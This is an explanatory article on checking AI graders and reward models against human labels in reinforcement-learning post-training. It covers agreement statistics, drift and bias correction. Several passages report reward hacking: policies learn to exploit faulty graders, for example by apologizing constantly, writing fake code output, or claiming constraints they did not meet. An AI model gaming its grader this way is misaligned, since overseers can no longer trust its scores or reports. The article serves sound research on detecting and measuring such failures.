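# Checking AI Graders Against Human Labels in Post-Training

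## What is an AI feedback model, and why check it against human labels?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, by predicting the next word across a large amount of text. Post-training then trains the model to follow instructions and behave as its developers intend. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. An automated system called an AI feedback model, or grader, supplies nearly all of these scores. Checking a grader against human labels means testing whether its scores match competent people's judgments of the same answers.

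### One training step

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model of seven billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, and a single step of their training shows the mechanism. The policy, meaning the model in training, receives a question and writes 16 different answers to it. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads each answer beside a list of criteria and returns a score. An algorithm named GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), then compares each answer with the others in its group. It subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation:

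advantage of answer *i* = (score of answer *i* − mean score) / standard deviation of scores

Suppose the grader only passes or fails answers, and passes 4 of the 16. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passed answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. The update makes the passed answers more probable and the failed ones less probable. If one of the four passed answers is wrong, it still gets +1.73. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

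Post-training produces too many answers for people to score more than a sample. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes rounds of 512 prompts with 8 answers each for tasks judged by human preference, and 256 prompts with 16 answers each for reasoning. Both come to 4,096 answers per round. At a minute per answer, one person would need about 68 hours to score one round, and training runs for hundreds of rounds or more.

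### Kinds of grader

A reward model is a language model trained on preference labels to give an answer a numerical score. Each training example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, with the preferred one marked. Training minimizes −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ is the score of the preferred answer, *r*₂ is the score of the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as *r*₁ increases relative to *r*₂. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, a single score, such as 3.2, means nothing by itself.

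An LLM judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade answers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) asked a model to rate answers from 1 to 10. As the reward, they used the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each.

A rubric grader is an LLM judge that checks an answer against a written list of criteria and adds up the results. Gunjal and colleagues had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer, and gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. The score is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight, so an answer that meets two essential criteria and misses one important one gets 2.0/2.7, or 0.74. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. This gave better results overall,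 but GPT-4o-mini was both the grader in training and the judge in the evaluation.

When an answer has a fixed form, a program can grade it by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against tests. Real systems mix these methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports rule-based checkers for logic and code, model-based checkers for science questions, a reward model for preferences and a rubric grader for research reports. The rubric grader originally marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle verdict often disagreed with what experts preferred, so the developers reduced the three verdicts to two.

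### How AI feedback replaced much human labelling

In 2022, post-training still relied mostly on human labels. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers per prompt. They trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained the policy against that reward model. Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels for harmfulness with those of a model at Anthropic, which compared pairs of answers using about ten written principles. They kept human labels for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues at Google then compared the two kinds of label directly. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those of a baseline 71% of the time, against 73% for the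 policy trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues also estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used an LLM grader's verdicts on safety rules directly in training. They used their human-labelled set of 518 answers to tune the grader's prompts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes rubric grading as a standard way to train models on tasks without checkable answers.

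Human labels, which had been used to train the grader, thus came to be used largely to test it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the field, describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with the probability that an AI does. How well the AI's preferences match the person's, and how a mismatch affects the policy, are then empirical questions.

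### Gold labels and two kinds of mistake

A gold label is the verdict that a check treats as correct, though it may be wrong. It normally comes from trained people or experts. The outputs with gold labels form the gold sample, and an audit compares the grader's verdicts with the gold labels on a chosen sample. Many experiments save money by replacing people with a stand-in gold judge, which is a stronger AI model or a panel of models. Their results show how far a weaker grader departs from a stronger one, so they provide less evidence about human judgement.

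Take an invented audit of 500 answers:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans say good | 270 | 30 (false negatives) | 300 |
| Humans say bad | 40 (false positives) | 160 | 200 |

A false positive is a bad answer that the grader accepts. The false positive rate is the share of bad answers it accepts, here 40 of 200, or 20%. A false negative is a good answer that the grader rejects, here 30 of 300, or 10%. The grader and humans agree on 86% of the answers, but that figure doesn't show which kind of mistake is more common, and this varies a good deal between graders. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Math studies of this sort usually check graders against whether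 the final answer is correct, without having people read the answers afresh.

### Why training calls for a stricter check

A grader's errors can matter more in training than in evaluation, because training is in effect a search for answers that the grader overrates. When a grader is used only to report a score, the answers have not been optimized against it. Suppose it always gives a high score to answers containing a certain phrase, and one answer in a thousand contains that phrase. The reported score is then off by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which hardly matters. In training, however, the policy produces thousands of answers each round. Whenever a bad answer contains the phrase, it gets a reward it should not have, and the phrase becomes a little more likely next time. Over many rounds, a rare flaw can spread to most of the policy's output.

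*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run that collapsed after the policy learned to keep apologizing because the reward model scored apologies highly. This is called over-optimization, in which the grader's score keeps rising while quality by the gold standard stalls or falls. OpenAI's *Graders*, a developer guide to a grading service the company is now retiring, says that a policy that has exploited its grader scores highly with the grader and poorly with human experts. *Rubric Dropout* found this pattern in medical and scientific training, using a stronger AI judge as the gold standard. The policy learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers.

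Good accuracy on a fixed test set gives limited protection. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey, warn that a reward model's accuracy at telling good answers from bad may not track its usefulness in reinforcement learning. One reason appears in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which writes a judge's score as a sum:

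score = true quality + bias + noise

The policy can raise its average score by increasing either the quality term or the bias term, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish the two. A bias that is small in the audited answers may therefore be large in the answers the policy produces later in training.

### Random and systematic error

The noise and the bias in that sum correspond to random and systematic errors, and a policy can learn to trigger only the systematic ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, once we know whether the answer is truly right, the chance of error does not depend on the question or the answer's wording. An error is systematic if its chance does depend on them, for instance on a keyword or a format.

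For random errors a simple calculation applies. A perfect pass-or-fail grader separates good from bad answers by a full point on average. With errors, the gap shrinks to

*J* = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

The invented grader in the table has a *J* of 0.7, so the policy gets 70% of the signal, and training still favours good answers. At zero the policy has nothing to learn from, and below zero training favours bad answers. Policies often cope well with such noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the reward on 40% of the questions, and the policy still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without the flips. But another model in the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with flips on 30% of the questions, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level.

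To study systematic errors, Egashira and colleagues trained small models on sums of decimal numbers. A program computed the correct answers, so the experiment needed neither human labels nor a gold judge to stand in for them, and the researchers could choose which faults to add to the checker. One faulty checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The policy learned to begin its answers with that word and still did mostly sound arithmetic, but its accuracy plateaued at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a fault-free checker. Another faulty checker accepted any answer containing "python". The policy began writing Python-like code followed by a made-up output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

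The two words tend to appear in answers of different quality. Answers containing "Certainly" tended to be no worse than the rest, but a model that writes code it cannot run usually gets the arithmetic wrong, so rewarding the code taught a bad habit. The false positive rate at the start of training did not predict how much harm a checker did. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm.

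Systematic false negatives were milder. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one policy switched to Chinese and went on learning.

These results come from small models, a single arithmetic task and artificial faults. A natural fault can stay harmless. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programming tasks in which incomplete tests accepted wrong code. This added about 8 points to the training reward, but accuracy on held-out problems barely changed, and the false positives did not increase over 800 steps. An audit therefore has to look for what triggers a grader's errors as well as count them.

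The distinction also explains why agreement among AI graders is weak evidence that they are right, since they may share the same biases. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise, high-bias. This is a fair rule of thumb, although human labellers share habits too. In work by Mu and colleagues, some annotators favoured answers that gave users at risk of self-harm an American hotline number, which would not have helped people elsewhere.

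### Three sources of drift

An audit describes a grader at one moment. Drift is a systematic change over time in how the grader's verdicts differ from gold labels. It can come from a change in the policy, the grader or the human standard, and it matters which one changed because each requires a different fix.

Every training run is meant to change the policy's answers. A reward model usually learns from answers that an early version of the policy wrote. As training continues, the policy's answers look less like those examples, and the reward model becomes what Lee and colleagues call "stale". *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimization as a case of covariate shift, which means applying a model to inputs distributed differently from those it was fitted to. According to its analysis, a reward model that cannot represent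 human preferences exactly may mislead training even with unlimited data from the early policy. An LLM judge that never learned from the policy's answers does not become stale in this sense, but stronger answers can still be harder to judge. In a measurement from outside reinforcement learning, one LLM grader in Gupta and Joshi's survey, working without a reference answer, correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The remedy for this kind of drift is to label fresh answers from the current policy.

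The grader changes when its developers replace the underlying model, edit the prompt or rewrite a rubric. Mu and colleagues tested their safety grader with models of four sizes, and its average accuracy against the researchers' own labels ranged from 44% with the smallest to 94% with the largest. Changing the scoring rule can also change the results. After the developers of Step 3.5 Flash merged three verdicts into two, the same judge could give the same report a different reward. Developers can anticipate most of these changes because model suppliers such as OpenAI put dates in their version names, but an audit of one version does not carry over to the next.

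The human standard changes when people change their minds about what a good answer is. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant learned to give them. When evaluating Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness first when labelling training data, then truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A grader that matched the earlier labels perfectly would fail an audit under the later instructions, even if the answers and its prompt stayed the same. Retraining it on the old labels would only reinforce the old standard, so the gold sample needs new labels.

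## How are gold labels made and compared with a grader's verdicts?

Developers usually check a grader before training begins, often on a few hundred answers or fewer. They write down what counts as a good answer, choose a sample of answers, have people label them, settle the labellers' disagreements and compare the final labels with the grader's verdicts. A mistake at any step can make a grader look better than it is.

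### Making the gold labels

Labellers need a guideline specific enough that different people would reach the same verdict. At OpenAI, Mu and colleagues started from a policy that sorts requests into those to fulfil, those to refuse briefly, and those to decline with sympathy, which come mainly from people at risk of self-harm. They broke the policy into 21 yes-or-no statements about an answer, which they call propositions, such as that it contains a short apology or that it uses judgmental language. In their experience, language models classify such narrow points more accurately than they rate an answer against a whole policy.

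Gaps in the instructions to annotators can do a lot of damage. For a comparison run, Mu and colleagues asked experienced annotators to collect four diverse answers to each request and rate them from 1 to 7, but didn't say how many of the four should be refusals. Only a third of the safe requests had a refusal among their poorly rated answers. A policy trained on these ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation set. The ratings may all have been correct, but they included too few poorly rated refusals of safe requests, which the reward model needed. The researchers had to add refusals by hand and train again.

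The people who label the sample should not see the grader's verdicts. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some with labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's. On some labels, the model's F1 (an accuracy score between 0 and 1) was up to 0.56 higher when the researchers scored it against the assisted labels instead of the unassisted ones. A developer who asks people to approve a grader's verdicts is therefore partly measuring how much the verdicts influence them.

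Even careful labellers disagree, and how they settle their disagreements affects the result. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) is a good small-scale example, although its judge detects lies for an evaluation and doesn't supply training rewards. Two annotators independently labelled 60 items, seeing only the dialogue and the relevant facts. They then agreed on a label for each disputed item, still without seeing the judge's output. The researchers tuned the judge's prompt on 30 items and had the other 30 labelled only after the prompt was final. They also ran each candidate judge three times to count how often its verdicts changed.

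*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) introduces a benchmark for code that relies on packages or functions that don't exist. The researchers labelled 138 responses blind, then re-examined every response on which their label differed from the judge's. Agreement after this review was 94%. Reviewing only the disagreements can only raise agreement, because a response that both the person and the judge got wrong is never reviewed. The final labels may well be better than the first ones, but they make the judge look more accurate than it is. One remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements as well, and to hide which label came from the judge.

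### The Rule-Based Rewards gold set

Mu and colleagues used their propositions to build Rule-Based Rewards, a safety reward for training OpenAI's models. A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer, and the method adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to an ordinary reward model's score. To check and improve the estimates, the researchers labelled 518 answers by hand: 268 to requests the model should fulfil, 132 to requests it should refuse briefly, and 118 to requests it should decline with sympathy. They had used a language model to write good and bad examples of each kind of behaviour for this sample.

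For each proposition, the researchers ran the grader's prompt on the gold set, looked at the mistakes, rewrote the prompt and tried again. The largest grader reached an average accuracy of 93.6%, but its accuracy on single propositions ranged from 82.9% to 99.6%. Here are five of the 21, with graders of four sizes:

| Proposition | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains threatening language | 2.9% | 97.6% | 97.7% | 99.6% |
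| Contains disallowed content | 7.4% | 92.5% | 92.9% | 96.9% |
| Contains a short apology | 38.5% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 90.9% |
| Suggests specific solutions | 54.4% | 45.7% | 53.8% | 86.2% |
| Fully complies with the request | 37.0% | 61.8% | 64.6% | 82.9% |

Average accuracy across the five propositions hides the fact that the large grader was least accurate on whether an answer fully complies. That proposition is arguably the hardest to judge, and it matters a good deal in a system meant to reduce needless refusals.

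The accuracies in the top two rows may also be misleading. For each of threatening language and disallowed content, the two smallest graders' accuracies add up to almost exactly 100%, as we would expect if one grader nearly always answered yes and the other nearly always answered no. Few answers contain threats, so a grader that never reports one would be right about 97% of the time. A grader with 97.6% accuracy on a rare fault may therefore be unable to detect that fault at all.

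The 93.6% is also probably too high, because the researchers used the same gold set for tuning and measuring. They adjusted the prompts against it and, for their evaluations, also used it to optimize the cut-off that turns each probability into a yes or a no. An appendix splits the 518 answers into 351 for training and 167 for testing, but the printed margins of error fit a sample of about 518. The margin for the 82.9% figure is 1.6 points, whereas 167 answers would give about 2.9. The reported accuracies therefore seem to include the answers used to tune the prompts. Each further round of tuning on a gold set makes the accuracy measured on it less trustworthy.

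A grader used for both training and evaluation could repeat its own mistakes, so Mu and colleagues also had people evaluate the finished policies. Team members who knew the content policy well labelled answers from three trained policies in random order, without knowing which one had written each answer. They judged that the policy trained with Rule-Based Rewards avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and needless refusals 97.0% of the time. The automated evaluation, which used different prompts, gave 94.0% and 95.0%. Both evaluations ranked the three policies in the same order on a score combining safety and helpfulness. This is good evidence that the grader was useful, but it doesn't show how accurate the grader was on single answers.

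### Measures of agreement

Suppose people pass 180 of 200 answers and fail 20. The grader passes 178 of the good answers and 12 of the bad ones:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 178 | 2 | 180 |
| People fail | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match:

raw agreement = (178 + 8) / 200 = 93%

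This sounds impressive until we notice that a grader that passed everything would score 90%. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that two independent raters would reach by chance if they passed answers at the same rates as the people and the grader. Here people pass 90% of answers and the grader passes 95%:

chance agreement = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.5

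A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The grader's agreement was 7 points above chance out of a possible 14, so its kappa was 0.5.

Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job by counting disagreements:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

To find the expected disagreement, we pool all 400 labels, of which 370 are passes and 30 are fails, and draw two at random. They differ 13.9% of the time. The observed disagreement is 7%, so alpha is 1 − 0.07/0.139, or about 0.50. With two raters and two verdicts, alpha and kappa are nearly the same. Alpha is more useful when there are several labellers, when some of them skipped items, or when the labels form a scale. On a scale, it can count the difference between 4 and 5 as smaller than that between 1 and 5. Alpha is also a good measure of how well the human labellers agree with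 one another. If they reach only 0.5 among themselves, a grader's 0.5 may reflect an unclear guideline more than a poor grader.

Sensitivity and specificity treat the human label as correct and look at good and bad answers separately:

sensitivity = good answers passed / all good answers = 178 / 180 = 98.9%

specificity = bad answers failed / all bad answers = 8 / 20 = 40%

The false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. This grader agrees with people 93% of the time but accepts 60% of bad answers. The sample has only 20 bad answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

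Lopsided samples like this one are common. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes human ratings of machine-written summaries on a scale from 1 to 5, and 89% of the ratings for factual consistency were 5. Mistral-v3, one of the models tested, gave a 5 to 97% of the summaries. It therefore had to match the human ratings at least 86% of the time (89 + 97 − 100), even if all its lower ratings fell on summaries that humans rated 5. Another model, Gemini-Pro, gave a 5 to only 18%, so its raw agreement had to be low even if it ranked the summaries well.

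The mix of good and bad answers can also change agreement when the grader stays the same. If the invented grader graded 100 good and 100 bad answers, its sensitivity and specificity would still be 98.9% and 40%, but raw agreement would fall from 93% to 69% and kappa from 0.5 to 0.39. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compares judges with people's labels on 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. The training judge agreed with people on 92% of answers on average, and for most of the judges tested, agreement was higher after training. The paper takes this as evidence that the policy had not exploited the judge, but a judge that errs mainly on bad answers will agree with people more often whenever the policy writes fewer of them. The paper's separate counts of false positives and false negatives at each stage are better evidence.

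Definitions of the false positive rate also vary. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* required candidate judges to have a kappa of at least 0.70 and a false positive rate of at most 15%, but it defines that rate as the share of the judge's "lie" labels that people rejected. The equivalent figure for the invented grader is the share of its passes that people failed, which is 12 of 190, or 6.3%. The grader would therefore meet the 15% limit even though it accepts most of the bad answers, but its kappa would have ruled it out.

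### Why false positives matter most in training

The hypothetical grader looks good because only a tenth of the sampled answers are bad. In training, the proportions can be reversed, because most of a policy's answers to a hard question are wrong.

If all 16 of the policy's answers to a question are wrong, a perfect grader fails every one, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. The invented grader would pass about 10 of the 16. Each of those would get an advantage of +0.77 and each of the others −1.29, so the update would make ten wrong answers more probable. Over many questions, the effects of such updates tend to cancel out if the grader's errors are random, but not if they are systematic. False negatives do less harm when all 16 answers are right, because failing a few of them only shifts the policy from some correct answers to others.

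Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to the speed of learning. In their model of GRPO, the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad ones by

*J* / σ

where *J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the same quantity as before, and σ is the standard deviation of the grader's scores for that question. The invented grader has a *J* of 0.39. On a question where half the answers are bad, the formula gives a gap of 0.96, against 2.0 for a perfect grader. Where 90% are bad, the gap is 0.81 against 3.33. The policy thus gets about half of the signal on the medium question but only a quarter on the hard one, where it has most to learn. A grader with the two error rates swapped, which rejected 60% of good answers and accepted 1% of bad ones, would have the same *J* but keep just over half of the signal on the hard question.

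The experiments are consistent with this, though the difference is small. Rad and colleagues trained a model to write Python programs, with unit tests as the standard, and flipped some verdicts at random. According to Gupta and Joshi, at a *J* of 0.3 the model's accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. Even with no flips, it reached only 20.8%.

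Rad and colleagues also predict that, if a grader's errors are random and *J* is above zero, a policy eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect grader. The invented grader would then only slow training down. The table of counts doesn't show whether its errors are random, so someone has to read the 12 bad answers that it passed and look for what they share. An auditor can still use the sensitivity and specificity from the table to correct the grader's average score for its known errors.

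### Checking a stand-in gold judge

Many recent studies of training graders take their gold labels from a stand-in judge and have people check only that judge. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which tests whether small models can apply rubrics cheaply enough to supply rewards. Each rubric in their main test set has two hard requirements, each with a weight of 3, and four softer quality criteria, each with a weight of 1.

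For the human audit, the researchers drew 50 questions, picked two answers to each, and shuffled the 100 answers. Annotators from the research team marked each criterion as satisfied or not without seeing GPT-4o's labels or scores. Their labels matched GPT-4o's on 90.9% of the 600 decisions, weighted by importance. The researchers also added up the criteria to see which answer in each pair was better, and the annotators and GPT-4o agreed on 48 of the 50 pairs (96.0%).

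Both figures depend on the study's design. The two hard requirements carry 60% of the weight, and people and GPT-4o agreed on these more often than on qualities such as completeness and clarity, so an unweighted figure would probably be lower. The researchers also chose pairs to which GPT-4o had given different scores, which removed the closest calls. A later audit of trained policies shows the effect of leaving out close calls. People compared 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers set aside ties and uncertain cases. Human and GPT-4o preferences matched on 69 of the remaining 72 pairs.

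Nobody compared the small judges with human labels. For a model of 1.7 billion parameters, the best method that didn't tune the model was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It matched GPT-4o on 87.5% of weighted decisions. If that figure and GPT-4o's agreement with people both held on the same answers, the probe's agreement with people could be anywhere from 78% to 97%, depending on how much its disagreements with GPT-4o overlap with people's. If the two sets of disagreements were independent, it would be about 81%. To find the actual figure, a developer has to compare the small judge's verdicts with human labels.

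### Agreement as a guide to training results

Agreement with gold labels separates very poor graders from usable ones, but it is less useful for picking the best. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the question on a larger scale. They took 12 models as graders for rubrics in medicine, law and finance, and trained policies of up to eight billion parameters against them. Three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, stood in for human labellers, both to measure the graders' agreement and to score the trained policies. The researchers reported agreement mainly as F1:

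F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Precision is the share of the grader's passes that the gold standard also passes. On the medical questions, the grader GPT oss 20B had an F1 of 0.81, and the policy trained against it scored 0.37. Grok 4.20 had a lower F1, 0.71, but its policy scored higher, at 0.46. The weakest grader, LFM2 24B, matched the stand-ins on about half of the criteria. The smallest policy trained against it fell from 0.29 to 0.03, and its answers shrank to about one token. Training against a grader with a moderate F1 could also lower scores. With Qwen3 8B, whose F1 was 0.74, an eight-billion-parameter policy scored 0.11, compared with 0.33 without training.

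Some of the disorder may come from the gold labels. The three stand-ins agreed with one another on only 84% to 91% of criteria, and the better graders agreed with them on 82% to 86%, so differences of a few points between good graders are hard to interpret. People checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's labels and found no errors, but a sample that small still allows for an error rate of nearly 6%.

Another, more basic reason that higher agreement doesn't always lead to better training is that GRPO compares answers to the same question. The grader has to put those answers in the right order, and agreement averaged over all criteria doesn't measure this. In a related result from Xie and colleagues, a probe on an eight-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-4o slightly better than one on a 1.7-billion-parameter model but trained a worse policy (0.506 against 0.643, as graded by GPT-4o). They suggest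 that the larger model's probe gave many answers nearly the same high score, which left GRPO with little to tell them apart. Comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt, as in their human audit, tests the ordering GRPO relies on more directly than counting matched criteria does.

### Checking reasons as well as verdicts

A grader can also reach the right verdict for a reason that fails on other answers. Many LLM judges write out their reasons before the verdict, so people can check the reasons too. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this check into a measure called rationale consistency.

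The researchers started from HelpSteer3, a collection in which human experts compared two answers to a prompt and explained their preference. They took 250 comparisons from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and technology, and languages other than English. GPT-5 split each explanation into three to seven separate, concrete criticisms, and the researchers inspected 93 of these lists and judged them faithful. Each model under test then chose the better answer and listed its top five reasons. Another model scored from 0 to 1 how fully those reasons covered each human criticism. Each reason could count towards only one criticism, so that a single vague remark couldn't earn credit more than once.

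rationale consistency = total score of the best one-to-one matching / number of human reasons, averaged over all comparisons

The gold reasons thus came from people, but AI models did the splitting and matching. When Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, the scores were almost identical (R² of 0.983). On 207 creative-writing comparisons labelled by other people, models ranked in much the same order (correlation of 0.85).

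The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the same answer as the experts about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. For example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for an app named Tips, urging people to play in advance to relieve stress. The experts and both models preferred the second of two answers. The experts objected that the first left out the app's name, used hashtags and ran over the limit, and that the second didn't mention playing in advance. o3's reasons covered three of these four points, while o3-mini's covered none. The favorable features o3-mini listed were the emoji, the clear labels and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters.

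An audit of verdicts would count both models as correct here. But a policy trained with o3-mini as its grader might learn to claim that it had kept to the limit when it hadn't.

Training a judge only to match human verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Wang and colleagues trained judges this way, rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. They then trained judges with a reward equal to a score for the reasons if the verdict was correct, and zero if it was wrong. Rationale consistency rose to 0.37, and the larger of their two judges reached 82.0% accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, compared with 75.7% after verdict-only training. Rewarding the reasons alone didn't work, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

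The better judge was also the better grader to train a policy against. Wang and colleagues trained one policy against each kind of judge and tested both policies on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark that an AI judge scores. On creative writing, the policy trained against the judge that had learned from reasons scored 69.1%, and the other policy scored 62.0%. On hard technical prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

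The measure gives no credit for a sound objection that the human experts didn't think of, and a model limited to five reasons can't score more than 5/7, or 0.71, when the experts listed seven. A judge may also have reached its verdict in some way other than its written reasons suggest, so good reasons don't prove that the verdict depended on them. Bad reasons are more informative because they can suggest a test. If a judge praises a heading for describing the text as short, an auditor can write a long answer with the same heading and see whether it passes.

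## How many gold labels are needed, and how do they correct a grader's bias?

A developer often wants to know what share of a policy's answers are good. The grader can score all of them, but its mistakes bias its pass rate. Gold labels from people don't have that bias, but people can label only a few hundred answers, so a pass rate based on those labels alone is imprecise. Statistical corrections use the gold labels to measure the grader's errors, then adjust its pass rate on the larger set of answers.

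Suppose a grader passes 7,000 of 10,000 answers. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* answers is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here 0.46 percentage points. A 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, so the developer might report a pass rate of 70% ± 0.9 percentage points. That margin covers only random variation in which answers the policy wrote. If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the true share of good answers is 66.7%, which is outside the reported range. Grading another million answers would only narrow the range around the wrong number.

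### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

The Rogan-Gladen correction comes from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let θ be the true share of good answers. The grader passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, so

pass rate = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

Setting this equal to 0.7 gives θ = 0.4/0.6, or 66.7%. In general,

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

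The denominator is *J*, which also measures how much training signal remains after random errors. We can check the answer by counting. The grader passes 6,000 of the 6,667 good answers and 1,000 of the 3,333 bad ones, for a total of 7,000.

The equation also shows how raw pass rates differ from the true share of good answers. This grader passes 30% of answers when all of them are bad and 90% when all of them are good. Its pass rate is too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above. A 10-point increase in the true share raises the pass rate by only 6 points.

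*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction on a simulated grader with these error rates, using 1,000 graded answers and 200 gold labels. Over 10,000 repetitions, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true share.

A real developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the gold sample, which adds uncertainty. If the gold sample has *m*₁ good answers and *m*₀ bad ones, the variance (the square of the standard error) is approximately

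[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀] / *J*²

The three terms come from the graded answers, the good gold answers and the bad gold answers. Dividing by *J*² magnifies all of them. At a *J* of 0.6 the variance is 2.8 times the bracketed sum, and at 0.2 it is 25 times the sum.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It subtracts the grader's mean error on the gold sample from its overall pass rate, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Survey statisticians already called this calculation the difference estimator.

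Suppose people label 200 further answers, drawn at random from the same source as the 10,000:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 117 | 13 | 130 |
| People fail | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

On these answers the grader passes 69% and people pass 65%, so the grader's mean error is +4 points:

estimate = 70% − (69% − 65%) = 66%

The same sum can be written as 65% + (70% − 69%), which makes the grader's contribution easier to see. People judged 65% of the sample good. The grader passed 69% of the sample and 70% of the full set, so the sample was probably a little worse than average, and the estimate rises by one point to 66%.

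However bad the grader is, this estimate is unbiased, because the grader's two pass rates are equal on average and cancel out. A bad grader makes it less precise, though. With *m* gold labels, the variance is

(variance of the grader's verdicts)/*n* + (variance of the grader's errors)/*m*

If the errors vary more than the human labels do, the developer would do better to ignore the grader. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the grader's contribution a weight, λ:

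estimate = 65% + λ × (70% − 69%)

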